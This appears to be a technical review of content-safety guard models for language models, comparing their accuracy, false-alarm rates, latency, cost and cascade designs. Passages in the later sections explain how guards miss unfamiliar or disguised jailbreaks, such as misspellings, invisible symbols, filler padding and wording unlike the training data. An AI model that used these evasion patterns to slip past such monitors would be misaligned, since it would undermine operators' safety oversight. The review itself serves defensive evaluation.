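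Artificial Analysis separately measures specificity, the share of harmless prompts that a guard allows (one minus the false positive rate). It plots specificity against recall for each dataset and does not name an overall winner. Some guards catch more harmful prompts but also block more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis recommends high specificity for consumer chat and creative tools, and high recall for medical products and child safety.

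To measure latency, Artificial Analysis sent 450 of the prompts to each guard, one at a time, and recorded the time until the complete output was ready. This is a fair measure for operators who need the whole output, but it overstates the delay for those who can act on the first token, as they can with Llama Guard. The company ran the open models on NVIDIA B200-class data-centre GPUs, but it could reach OpenAI's moderation service only over the internet.

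The most useful part of the article may be the prompts, which Artificial Analysis publishes in full. Guards with a fixed policy ran with their own templates. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, following the structure OpenAI recommends. It contains definitions, nine kinds of violation, an exemption for harmless mentions of sensitive topics, and six examples. One example allows a romantic scene between consenting adults, so the guard would lose points on any test set that counts such a request as harmful.

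The policies also differ between guards. The policy for IBM's Granite Guardian lists jailbreak attempts as a violation, but the one for gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't. ShieldGemma received a single broad rule about dangerous content that covers weapons, fraud, hate and privacy, although Google trained it on one type of harm at a time. A low score for ShieldGemma in this benchmark could therefore reflect how it was asked, as in Mistral's comparison.

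### Mozilla.ai's runs of four guards

Mozilla.ai, which makes tools for building AI agents, released a common interface for guards, described in *Introducing any-guardrail*, and has used it to measure several of them. The figures below are percentages from its documentation pages *gpt-oss-safeguard*, *Qwen3Guard*, *Llama Guard* and *Nemotron Content Safety*. WildGuardMix is the larger collection that includes WildGuardTest. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, and OR-Bench uses harmless prompts that look harmful to test for needless refusals.

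| Measure | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard-Gen | Llama Guard 3 | Nemotron Reasoning 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, OpenAI Moderation | 82.5 | 79.8 | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| F1, Aegis | 77.6 | 86.3 | 76.5 | 85.3 |
| F1, WildGuardMix | 91.6 | 96.9 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| F1, JailbreakBench | 81.7 | 76.0 | 89.1 | 83.4 |
| **Average F1** | **83.4** | **84.8** | **83.2** | **85.0** |
| Harmless prompts flagged, XSTest | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 26.0 |
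| Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench | 43.9 | 81.4 | 12.6 | 67.4 |

The four averages are within two points of each other, but the guards make very different errors. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags one OR-Bench prompt in eight, and Qwen3Guard-Gen flags four in five.

JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, shows the same contrast. Qwen3Guard-Gen's F1 of 76.0% implies that it caught all the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 63 harmless ones. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 85 and wrongly flagged 23, and Llama Guard 3 caught 98 and wrongly flagged 22.

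Mozilla.ai does not state which model sizes it tested, or which policy and reasoning effort it used for gpt-oss-safeguard. Its software defaults to the 20b gpt-oss-safeguard, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode, NVIDIA's guard with reasoning switched off, and apparently the 1B Llama Guard 3. The samples seem small, since the OR-Bench results are all consistent with a set of 285 prompts. Mozilla.ai also notes that training data may have inflated the Aegis score of NVIDIA's guard.

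In *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai sensibly treats two scores as comparable only if the dataset version, label treatment, metric, threshold and test software are all the same. For example, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Gen scores 96.9% on WildGuardMix in Mozilla.ai's test, while the 8B version scores 88.9% on WildGuardTest prompts in the Qwen Team's own strict-mode test. Mozilla.ai must have used a different or easier sample, and it lists the dataset version as "unspecified".

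### Why gpt-oss-safeguard does well in one test and badly in another

The 20b model has an F1 of 84.9% in Mistral's comparison but 38.0% in the Domyn test. Mozilla.ai's average of 83.4% is close to Mistral's figure, although the datasets differ. Five differences could explain why the Domyn result is so much lower.

Differences in labels are the best-supported explanation. On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, where nearly everyone would agree on what is harmful, gpt-oss-safeguard catches 81% and 83% in the Domyn test, close to the 85% it seems to catch on JailbreakBench. Its recall drops sharply only on BeaverTails and RealToxicityPrompts. BeaverTails labels the harm in an answer, but Harsh and colleagues tested prompts alone, so a guard that applies the policy literally may find no violation in the question. Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner also do far worse on RealToxicityPrompts than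 on the plainly harmful requests.

Part of the gap between gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard-Gen comes from how readily each flags content. As the loose-mode figures showed, gpt-oss-safeguard flags little, and a stricter guard gains recall on this benchmark but raises more false alarms. Because gpt-oss-safeguard gives no numerical score, an operator cannot match a stricter guard by lowering a threshold.

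The policy text is a plausible cause, but outsiders cannot check it. Harsh and colleagues used a separate policy for each category but do not print them or explain which policy a harmless text was judged under. The model caught 8.6% of the profanity, which suggests that something was wrong with these policies, since a rule against swearing should be among the easiest to apply. If the guard judged each text only under the policy for the category that Perspective scored highest, it could also have been right to pass an insult because the policy it was given was about threats.

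Other testers have supplied quite different policies. OpenAI used its own internal policies and adapted one of them before testing on the OpenAI Moderation set. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for Taiwanese Mandarin, gave gpt-oss-safeguard Llama Guard's prompt template as its policy. Scores for gpt-oss-safeguard always measure the model together with the policy it was given, and no published experiment seems to vary the policy while keeping the test texts fixed.

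The difference in reasoning effort is unlikely to explain the 47-point gap in F1. Mistral used the highest setting, while Harsh and colleagues report default configurations, which would mean medium effort. In the SafePyramid tests, more effort barely helped GPT-5.5 with simple, independent rules. But nobody has published a comparison of effort settings for gpt-oss-safeguard on these datasets.

Output parsing, the step in which the test software extracts the label from the model's text, is also unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers excluded outputs that produced an error. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the recall figures correspond exactly to 83 of 103 HarmBench requests and 128 of 154 StrongREJECT requests, so no outputs were excluded from either set. The software might have counted unreadable outputs as "safe", but to be the main cause, such outputs would have to be much more common on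 RealToxicityPrompts than on the other sets. Publishing the raw outputs would settle this.

On this evidence, the 25% recall is a poor estimate of how well gpt-oss-safeguard would screen requests to a chatbot. The model still let through some requests in the test that other guards catch, including about one in five from HarmBench.

### Languages other than English

The Domyn test is only in English, and the multilingual comparisons of 2026 come mostly from teams presenting their own guard. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious. The team extracted rules from 17 regulatory sources, wrote test cases in each of 13 language settings without translation, and compared their own guard with 11 others. Their 7B model came first, but it had trained on 31,000 examples produced by much the same process as the test. Human annotators agreed with the test's labels in only 81.6%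 of cases, so small differences between guards' scores mean little.

A result is more credible when it goes against the interest of the team that reports it. *PGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 87.7% for the 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen on the multilingual toxic prompts of RTP-LX, and 84.7% for the best version of the paper's own guard. On two sets of jailbreak prompts, the same paper reports an average of 90.1% for the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream and 88.1% for NExT-Guard. NExT-Guard's developers had reported the opposite order on prompts.

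In *PGuard*, the best guard depends on the test set and on whether the guard judges prompts or responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), from another guard developer, shows a similar pattern on PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages. The 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen leads gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on prompts (84.3% to 83.0%) but trails it on responses (77.6% to 80.0%). *HaloGuard 2.0* takes some of these figures from other reports, so the test conditions may differ. The gpt-oss-safeguard scores show no collapse like the one in the Domyn test.

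### The designs side by side

The table lists the main designs and their results on the two outside tests that give comparable figures. The columns for Harsh and colleagues show the share of violations caught and the share of harmless texts flagged. The last column shows the average F1 over Mozilla.ai's four datasets. A dash means the guard was not in that test. All scores are percentages.

| Guard | Parameters | Output | Can the operator change the policy? | Caught, Harsh and colleagues | Harmless flagged, same test | F1, Mozilla.ai |
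|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22M or 86M, without embeddings | Probability of an attack | No | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B or 8B | One verdict word, then categories | To similar taxonomies | – | – | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | One verdict word, then categories | To similar taxonomies | 33.3 | 11.0 | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 0.6B to 8B | One of three labels, then categories | Only the mode | 84.0 | 46.0 | 84.8 |
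| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | 0.6B to 8B | One of three labels, then categories | Only the mode | 46.8 | 6.9 | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6B to 8B | Label probabilities for every token | Only the mode | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21B, 3.6B active | Written reasoning, then a label | Yes, in detail | 24.9 | 7.2 | 83.4 |
| GuardReasoner | 1B to 8B | Written reasoning, then three labels | No | 51.1 (without reasoning) | 22 | – |
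| REALGuard | 1B to 8B | Hidden reasoning, then labels | No | – | – | – |
| ShieldGemma | 2B to 27B | Probability of "yes" | One short rule at a time | 45.5 | 11.9 | – |
| Shieldstral | 3B | Probability of "yes" | One short question at a time | – | – | – |

Prompt Guard has no scores because it detects attacks, not harmful content. Mozilla.ai's catalogue, *Guardrails*, likewise lists injection detectors separately from content-safety guards.

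Qwen3Guard-Gen is again stricter than the Llama Guard series in both outside tests. In strict mode, it flags far more harmless texts than Llama Guard 4 does in the Domyn test and than Llama Guard 3 does on OR-Bench. Except on StrongREJECT, it also catches more violations than gpt-oss-safeguard, as it did in BELLS-O.

The ranking by F1 changes from test to test. Qwen3Guard-Gen leads gpt-oss-safeguard by 38 points in one outside test and by a little over one point in the other. In the Mozilla.ai tests, Llama Guard 3 comes first on two datasets and last on the other two. A difference of two or three points in average F1 is therefore no basis for choosing between these designs.

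ShieldGemma's low score in Mistral's comparison also looks specific to that test. The 9B version caught about 34% of the HarmBench prompts there, while the 2B version caught 82% of the HarmBench prompts in the Domyn test. Harsh and colleagues had removed the prompts about copyright, cybercrime and misinformation, which ShieldGemma's default rules don't cover. This fits the explanation that ShieldGemma mostly misses harms not included in the question it is given.

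Some evidence outside the Qwen Team's tests also suggests that Llama Guard 4 performs worse than Llama Guard 3. Wizwand's *Binary safety classification on PGP Response*, a machine-compiled leaderboard of second-hand results, lists an F1 of 63% for the 8B Llama Guard 3 and 49% for Llama Guard 4 on responses that appear to come from PolyGuardPrompts.

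## Speed, cost and the use of several guards in sequence

Most of these designs differ by only a few points of average F1, which is too little to choose between them, so speed and cost often decide which guard an operator can use. Reasoning guards are the most expensive to run because they generate hundreds of tokens for each verdict. Operators can limit this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap guard checks everything and passes only some items to a more expensive one.

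### Similar arithmetic, very different waits

The estimate of two operations per active parameter per token allows a rough comparison. Suppose three guards each check a 500-token text, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also reads a 1,000-token policy and writes 400 tokens of reasoning. These token counts are illustrative, and the figure for the 8B guard leaves out the instructions in its template.

| Guard | Active parameters | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations |
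|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 86 million | 500 | 0 | 0.086 trillion |
| Generative guard, one-token verdict | 8 billion | 500 | 1 | 8 trillion |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 3.6 billion | 1,500 | 400 | 13.7 trillion |

The 8B guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b differ by less than a factor of two in the number of operations they need. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is still far slower because it writes its 400 reasoning tokens one after another. Writing them takes only 2.9 trillion of its operations but nearly all of its roughly 400 passes through the model. At about 100 tokens per second, the speed in the Wikimedia trial, the reasoning alone would take four seconds.

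Prefix caching reduces the arithmetic but not the main delay, which comes from writing 400 tokens. The policy comes first and is the same in every request, so the guard has to process the policy's 1,000 tokens only once. That lowers the total to 6.5 trillion operations, fewer than the 8B guard needs.

### Measured times

In the REALGuard paper, Liu and colleagues timed many guards on one setup, in batches of eight inputs.

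| Guard | Output tokens | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 3.1 | 29 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6B | 12.4 | 33 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, 8B, verdict only | 1.3 | 34 ms |
| REALGuard, 8B | 14.7 | 57 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 3.4 | 62 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 12.5 | 64 ms |
| WildGuard, 7B | 20.9 | 74 ms |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 54.4 | 244 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 285.2 | 792 ms |

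Output length explains much of this ranking. The 0.6B Qwen3Guard-Gen takes slightly longer than Llama Guard 3, which has 13 times as many parameters, because it writes 12 tokens instead of 3. Between the 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen and GuardReasoner, each additional token adds about 2.7 ms. Length doesn't explain why Llama Guard 4 takes twice as long as Llama Guard 3, since the two write about the same number of tokens. Llama Guard 4 does have more parameters, but only one and a half times as many.

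The extra time adds little accuracy in this comparison. GuardReasoner 8B averages 84.0% F1 across prompts, refusals and responses. The 0.6B Qwen3Guard-Gen in loose mode averages 83.0% and takes about 1/24 of the time.

This table leaves out Meta's time of 92.4 ms for the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 because it isn't comparable with the other times. Including it would make the encoder look three times as slow as Llama Guard 3, even though Llama Guard 3 needs about 90 times as many operations for the same text. Meta timed a full input of 512 tokens on an A100. The inputs in the REALGuard paper vary in length, and the paper doesn't name the GPU. The paper's times also appear to be averages over each batch, not the time a user waits.

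Using the same type of GPU doesn't make times comparable either. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, measured 14.4 ms for the first Prompt Guard, also on an A100. Meta reports the same speed for both versions, so the two measurements differ by a factor of six. Shorter prompts probably explain part of the gap, and different software may explain the rest.

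### The price of a million checks

An operator who rents a server can turn a time into a price. A million checks of t milliseconds each take t million milliseconds, and an hour has 3.6 million milliseconds, so

dollars per million checks = dollars per hour × t / 3.6

Majhi and colleagues made this calculation with Amazon's list prices from December 2025. The formula in their paper divides by 3,600, but their results match division by 3.6. For Prompt Guard, the calculation gives 1.006 × 14.407 / 3.6, or $4.03.

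| Model | Server price per hour | Time per check | Price per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees, no GPU) | $0.202 | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Prompt Guard, 86M | $1.006 | 14.4 ms | $4.03 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | $1.006 | 41.3 ms | $11.53 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | $1.006 | 60.2 ms | $16.84 |
| WildGuard, 7B | $1.21 | 418.2 ms | $140.78 |

The GPU times behind these prices come from an A100, which is faster than the GPUs in the priced servers, so the true cost per check would be higher. The models also handled one request at a time, and batching would lower the cost. At the same hourly price, WildGuard's 74 ms per input in the REALGuard paper would cost about $25 per million inputs, although the hardware may not be comparable.

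The formula also assumes that the server is never idle. An operator who rents a GPU server at $1.006 an hour and runs only a million Prompt Guard checks in a month pays about $734 for them, not the $4.03 given by the formula. For small services, cost depends more on the number of servers than on the time per check.

Companies that host open models usually charge by the token instead. If they quote prices per million tokens, the cost of the gpt-oss-safeguard example is

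dollars per million checks = 1,500 × input price + 400 × output price

Suppose that a host charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. A million checks, each with 1,500 input tokens and 400 output tokens, then cost 1,500 × 0.10 + 400 × 0.50, or $350. A guard that answers the same input with one token would cost $150.50. Reasoning makes up about a fifth of the tokens but more than half of the bill, so an operator can save money by lowering the reasoning effort as well as by shortening the policy.

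### How a cascade trades recall for time

Suppose that a fast guard takes 20 ms to check an item and passes 5% of items to a slow guard that takes 1,500 ms. The average time is

20 + 0.05 × 1,500 = 95 ms

Running the slow guard on every item would take almost 16 times as long as running the guards in sequence. At $1.006 an hour, the sequence lowers the price per million checks from $419 to about $27. It averages 95 ms per item, but the verdict takes 20 ms for 95% of items and 1,520 ms for the rest.

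The saving reduces recall. If the fast guard passes on 97% of violations and the slow guard confirms 95% of those, the combined recall is

0.97 × 0.95 = 92%

The slow guard never receives what the fast guard misses, so improving the slow guard cannot raise the combined recall above 97%. The operator should therefore set a low threshold for the fast guard. If passing on 10% of items instead of 5% raised the fast guard's recall to 99%, the combined recall would be 94% and the average time 170 ms.

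A cascade can remove many false alarms. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 violations, and the fast guard sends 970 of the violations and 49,030 harmless requests to the slow guard. If the operator blocked all 50,000, only 1.9% of the blocked requests would be violations. If the slow guard instead flags 95% of these violations and 10% of these harmless requests, that leaves about 922 violations and 4,903 harmless requests, which raises precision to 16%. The 10% is deliberately high because the fast guard has already flagged these harmless requests, so a false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low.

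The example also shows who bears the delay. About 98% of the requests that wait for the slow guard are harmless.

An operator who wants higher recall can run two guards in parallel and block whatever either one flags. This suits guards with different tasks, such as Prompt Guard for attacks and Llama Guard for harmful content. The user waits only for the slower guard, but both guards have to process every item, and a false alarm from either one blocks a harmless item.

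### Passing on a topic: OpenAI's classifiers

The results of a cascade depend on how the fast guard selects items for the slower one. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to select content on the subject, whether or not it breaks a rule. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal reasoning model, then classifies that content under a detailed taxonomy.

Recognising a subject is easier than recognising harmful intent, so a small model can plausibly reach high recall. But it also passes on many harmless messages, such as questions from biology students. This may help explain why safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. OpenAI reports neither the share of content that its classifiers pass on nor their recall, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute they save or how much harmful content they miss.

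When OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner in the background to avoid delay, the user may read some harmful content before it intervenes.

*HaloGuard 1.0* recommends checking long texts in the background as well. It divides a text into overlapping windows and flags the whole text if any window is unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that start 2,048 tokens apart, a text of 10,000 tokens requires about four passes. The overlap makes it harder to hide a harmful request behind harmless filler, a tactic that would work against a guard that reads only the beginning.

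### Passing on uncertain cases: HaloGuard's two sizes

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes two prompt guards, one with 0.8 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The smaller guard can check every request and pass borderline cases to the larger one, and people can review those that remain uncertain. Each category has its own threshold, so an operator can choose a stricter setting for dangerous subjects.

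The technical report tests each model separately but gives no result for the two together. On seven sets of prompts, the smaller model has an average F1 of 90.9% and misses 9.5% of violations, while the larger has an average F1 of 92.1% and misses 7.7%. Running the larger model on every prompt would gain only 1.2 points of F1, and a cascade would probably gain less, because it would not correct mistakes the smaller model makes with high confidence. The two models were also trained on the same data, so they may make many of the same mistakes.

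It is unclear whether the larger model raises more or fewer false alarms than the smaller one. The results table gives false positive rates of 4.3% for the smaller model and 4.7% for the larger, but the abstract gives 3.5% for the larger. All these scores come from the developers.

### Learning what to pass on: SafeRoute

A fast guard's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to when to call the slow guard, because the slow guard may do no better on the same item. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network, the router, to predict when the slow guard would help. Their fast guard is the 1B version of Llama Guard 3, and their slow guard is the 8B version.

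The training label for the router is

- 1 if the small guard is wrong and the large guard is right
- 0 in all other cases, including those where both are wrong

The router's input is the small guard's hidden state at the last token. The guard has already computed this state for its own verdict, so the router adds little computation. Examples with label 1 are rare, so the researchers had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example.

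Lee and colleagues first calculated what a perfect choice between the small and large guards for each item would achieve on the WildGuard test data. The small guard alone has an F1 of 67.0% and the large one 70.5%. Using the large guard only where it corrects the small one would give 81.0%, with 5.1% of items passed to the large guard. This beats the large guard alone because the small guard is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. Making these choices requires knowing the correct answers, so 81.0% is an upper limit, not SafeRoute's result.

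The researchers calculated an F1 for the router's decisions, counting an item that needs the large guard as a positive. SafeRoute averaged 49.6% over six test sets, compared with 34.7% for a simpler rule that sends the large guard any item with a score between about 0.11 and 0.89. The simpler rule did better on OpenAI Moderation, with 41.7% against 35.0%. SafeRoute still makes many mistakes. If its average precision and recall were equal, it would miss about half of the items that need the large guard, and about half of those it sent there would not need it.

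Lee and colleagues report that SafeRoute's F1 for detecting harm is comparable to the large guard's, with a smaller increase in latency than the other rules they tested. The router overfitted to the training data when they gave it features from a separate encoder instead of the small guard's hidden state. Adding the large guard's hidden state improved the router's choices but took longer than running the large guard on everything.

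### GuardChain: three stages and a fixed margin

Majhi and colleagues built GuardChain, a cascade for detecting jailbreaks that begins without any neural network:

1. A list of text patterns catches known phrases from injections.
2. LightGBM, a collection of decision trees, scores the remaining prompts on an ordinary processor from the words and letter sequences they contain.
3. Mamba-130M, a small language model on a GPU, judges the prompts that LightGBM finds uncertain.

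LightGBM blocks prompts that score above 0.65 and allows those that score below 0.35. Prompts in between go to the GPU. The table compares the cascade with its parts. "Familiar" prompts come from the same nine collections as the training data, and "unfamiliar" ones come from five collections that LightGBM had not trained on.

| System | F1, familiar | Time, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | Time, unfamiliar |
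|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 96.8 | 49.4 ms | 41.2 | 49.4 ms |
| Mamba alone | 96.0 | 24.3 ms | 98.1 | 24.3 ms |
| GuardChain | 91.1 | 32.8 ms | 57.3 | 42.8 ms |

GuardChain is slower than Mamba alone on both tests. A cascade saves time only if its early stages are much faster than the last one, and LightGBM takes twice as long as Mamba. But GuardChain sends only 1.9% of familiar prompts to the GPU, so a million checks cost about $2.40 at the prices above, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone.

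The saving is smaller for unfamiliar prompts, 20.3% of which reach the GPU. The paper estimates $3.58 per million, counting only the cost of the stage that classifies each prompt. But prompts that reach the GPU have already gone through LightGBM, and including that cost raises the estimate to about $4.15.

GuardChain is also less accurate on familiar prompts than either model alone. Its lower F1 implies roughly 400 more errors than LightGBM makes on the 5,924 test prompts. The extra errors probably come from its list of text patterns, which decides 18% of the prompts. Text patterns are fast, but they also match harmless prompts that contain the same phrase as an attack, and no later stage can correct these errors. An operator should measure the list's false alarms separately before using it to block prompts.

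### Confident errors on unfamiliar attacks

The unfamiliar test contains 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. The text patterns and LightGBM together caught 889 attacks, or 28%. LightGBM had learned which words and letter sequences were common in its training attacks, so it often gave low scores to attacks with different wording and allowed them.

Adding Mamba brought the number of attacks caught to 1,286, or 40%. Most of the other 1,910 never reached Mamba, because LightGBM scored them below 0.35. Majhi and colleagues state that LightGBM confidently labelled 72% of the attacks harmless, but their figure includes 397 attacks that GuardChain passed on and caught. Without those, the share is at most 60%.

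A cascade that passes on only uncertain items has a serious problem with new kinds of attack. A low score can mean that a prompt is harmless or that it resembles nothing in the training data, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. A new attack can therefore score low and never reach the stronger guard, even though this is where an operator most needs it.

Mamba's own F1 on this test overstates how well it did. It caught 97.5% of the attacks but also flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, and false alarms hardly affect F1 when attacks are so common. The researchers also used one version of Mamba for all their tests, and its training data may have included all nine collections, even the "unfamiliar" ones. On the same test, Gemma 2, a larger language model, had an F1 of 79.5% when its training left out the five unfamiliar collections and 99.7% when it included them.

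Widening the margin improves the results, but more prompts then need a GPU. Another test disguised attacks with misspellings, swapped characters and invisible symbols, and apparently used a LightGBM model that had not trained on such text. With a margin of 0.05 on either side of 0.5, the cascade sent 3.6% of prompts to the GPU and had an F1 of 34.6%. With a margin of 0.35, it sent 34.4% and had an F1 of 64.5%, which is still poor.

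A learned router doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Majhi and colleagues trained one on familiar prompts, where it performed slightly better than a fixed margin of 0.10 and forwarded only 1.1% of prompts. On the disguised prompts, it forwarded 0.4% and its F1 fell to 31.4%, below the fixed margin's 38.7%. SafeRoute did better than the simpler rule on several test sets outside its training data, perhaps because it uses a language model's hidden state rather than a score based on particular words. But Lee and colleagues warn that its choices depend heavily on how well the training data represent real traffic.

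Combining guards that make different mistakes is more promising. On familiar prompts, only 23% of the errors made by either Mamba or another word-based classifier were made by both. A cascade can use such differences only on the items it passes to the second guard, so it has to pass on the right ones.

When violations are rare, sending the slow guard a random sample of what the fast guard allows finds few missed attacks. In the earlier example of a million requests, the fast guard misses 30 violations among the 950,000 items that it doesn't pass on to the slow guard. A 1% sample of those items contains 9,500 items and, on average, 0.3 violations. A more useful test is to run the fast guard on attacks from sources outside its training data and count how many it passes on.
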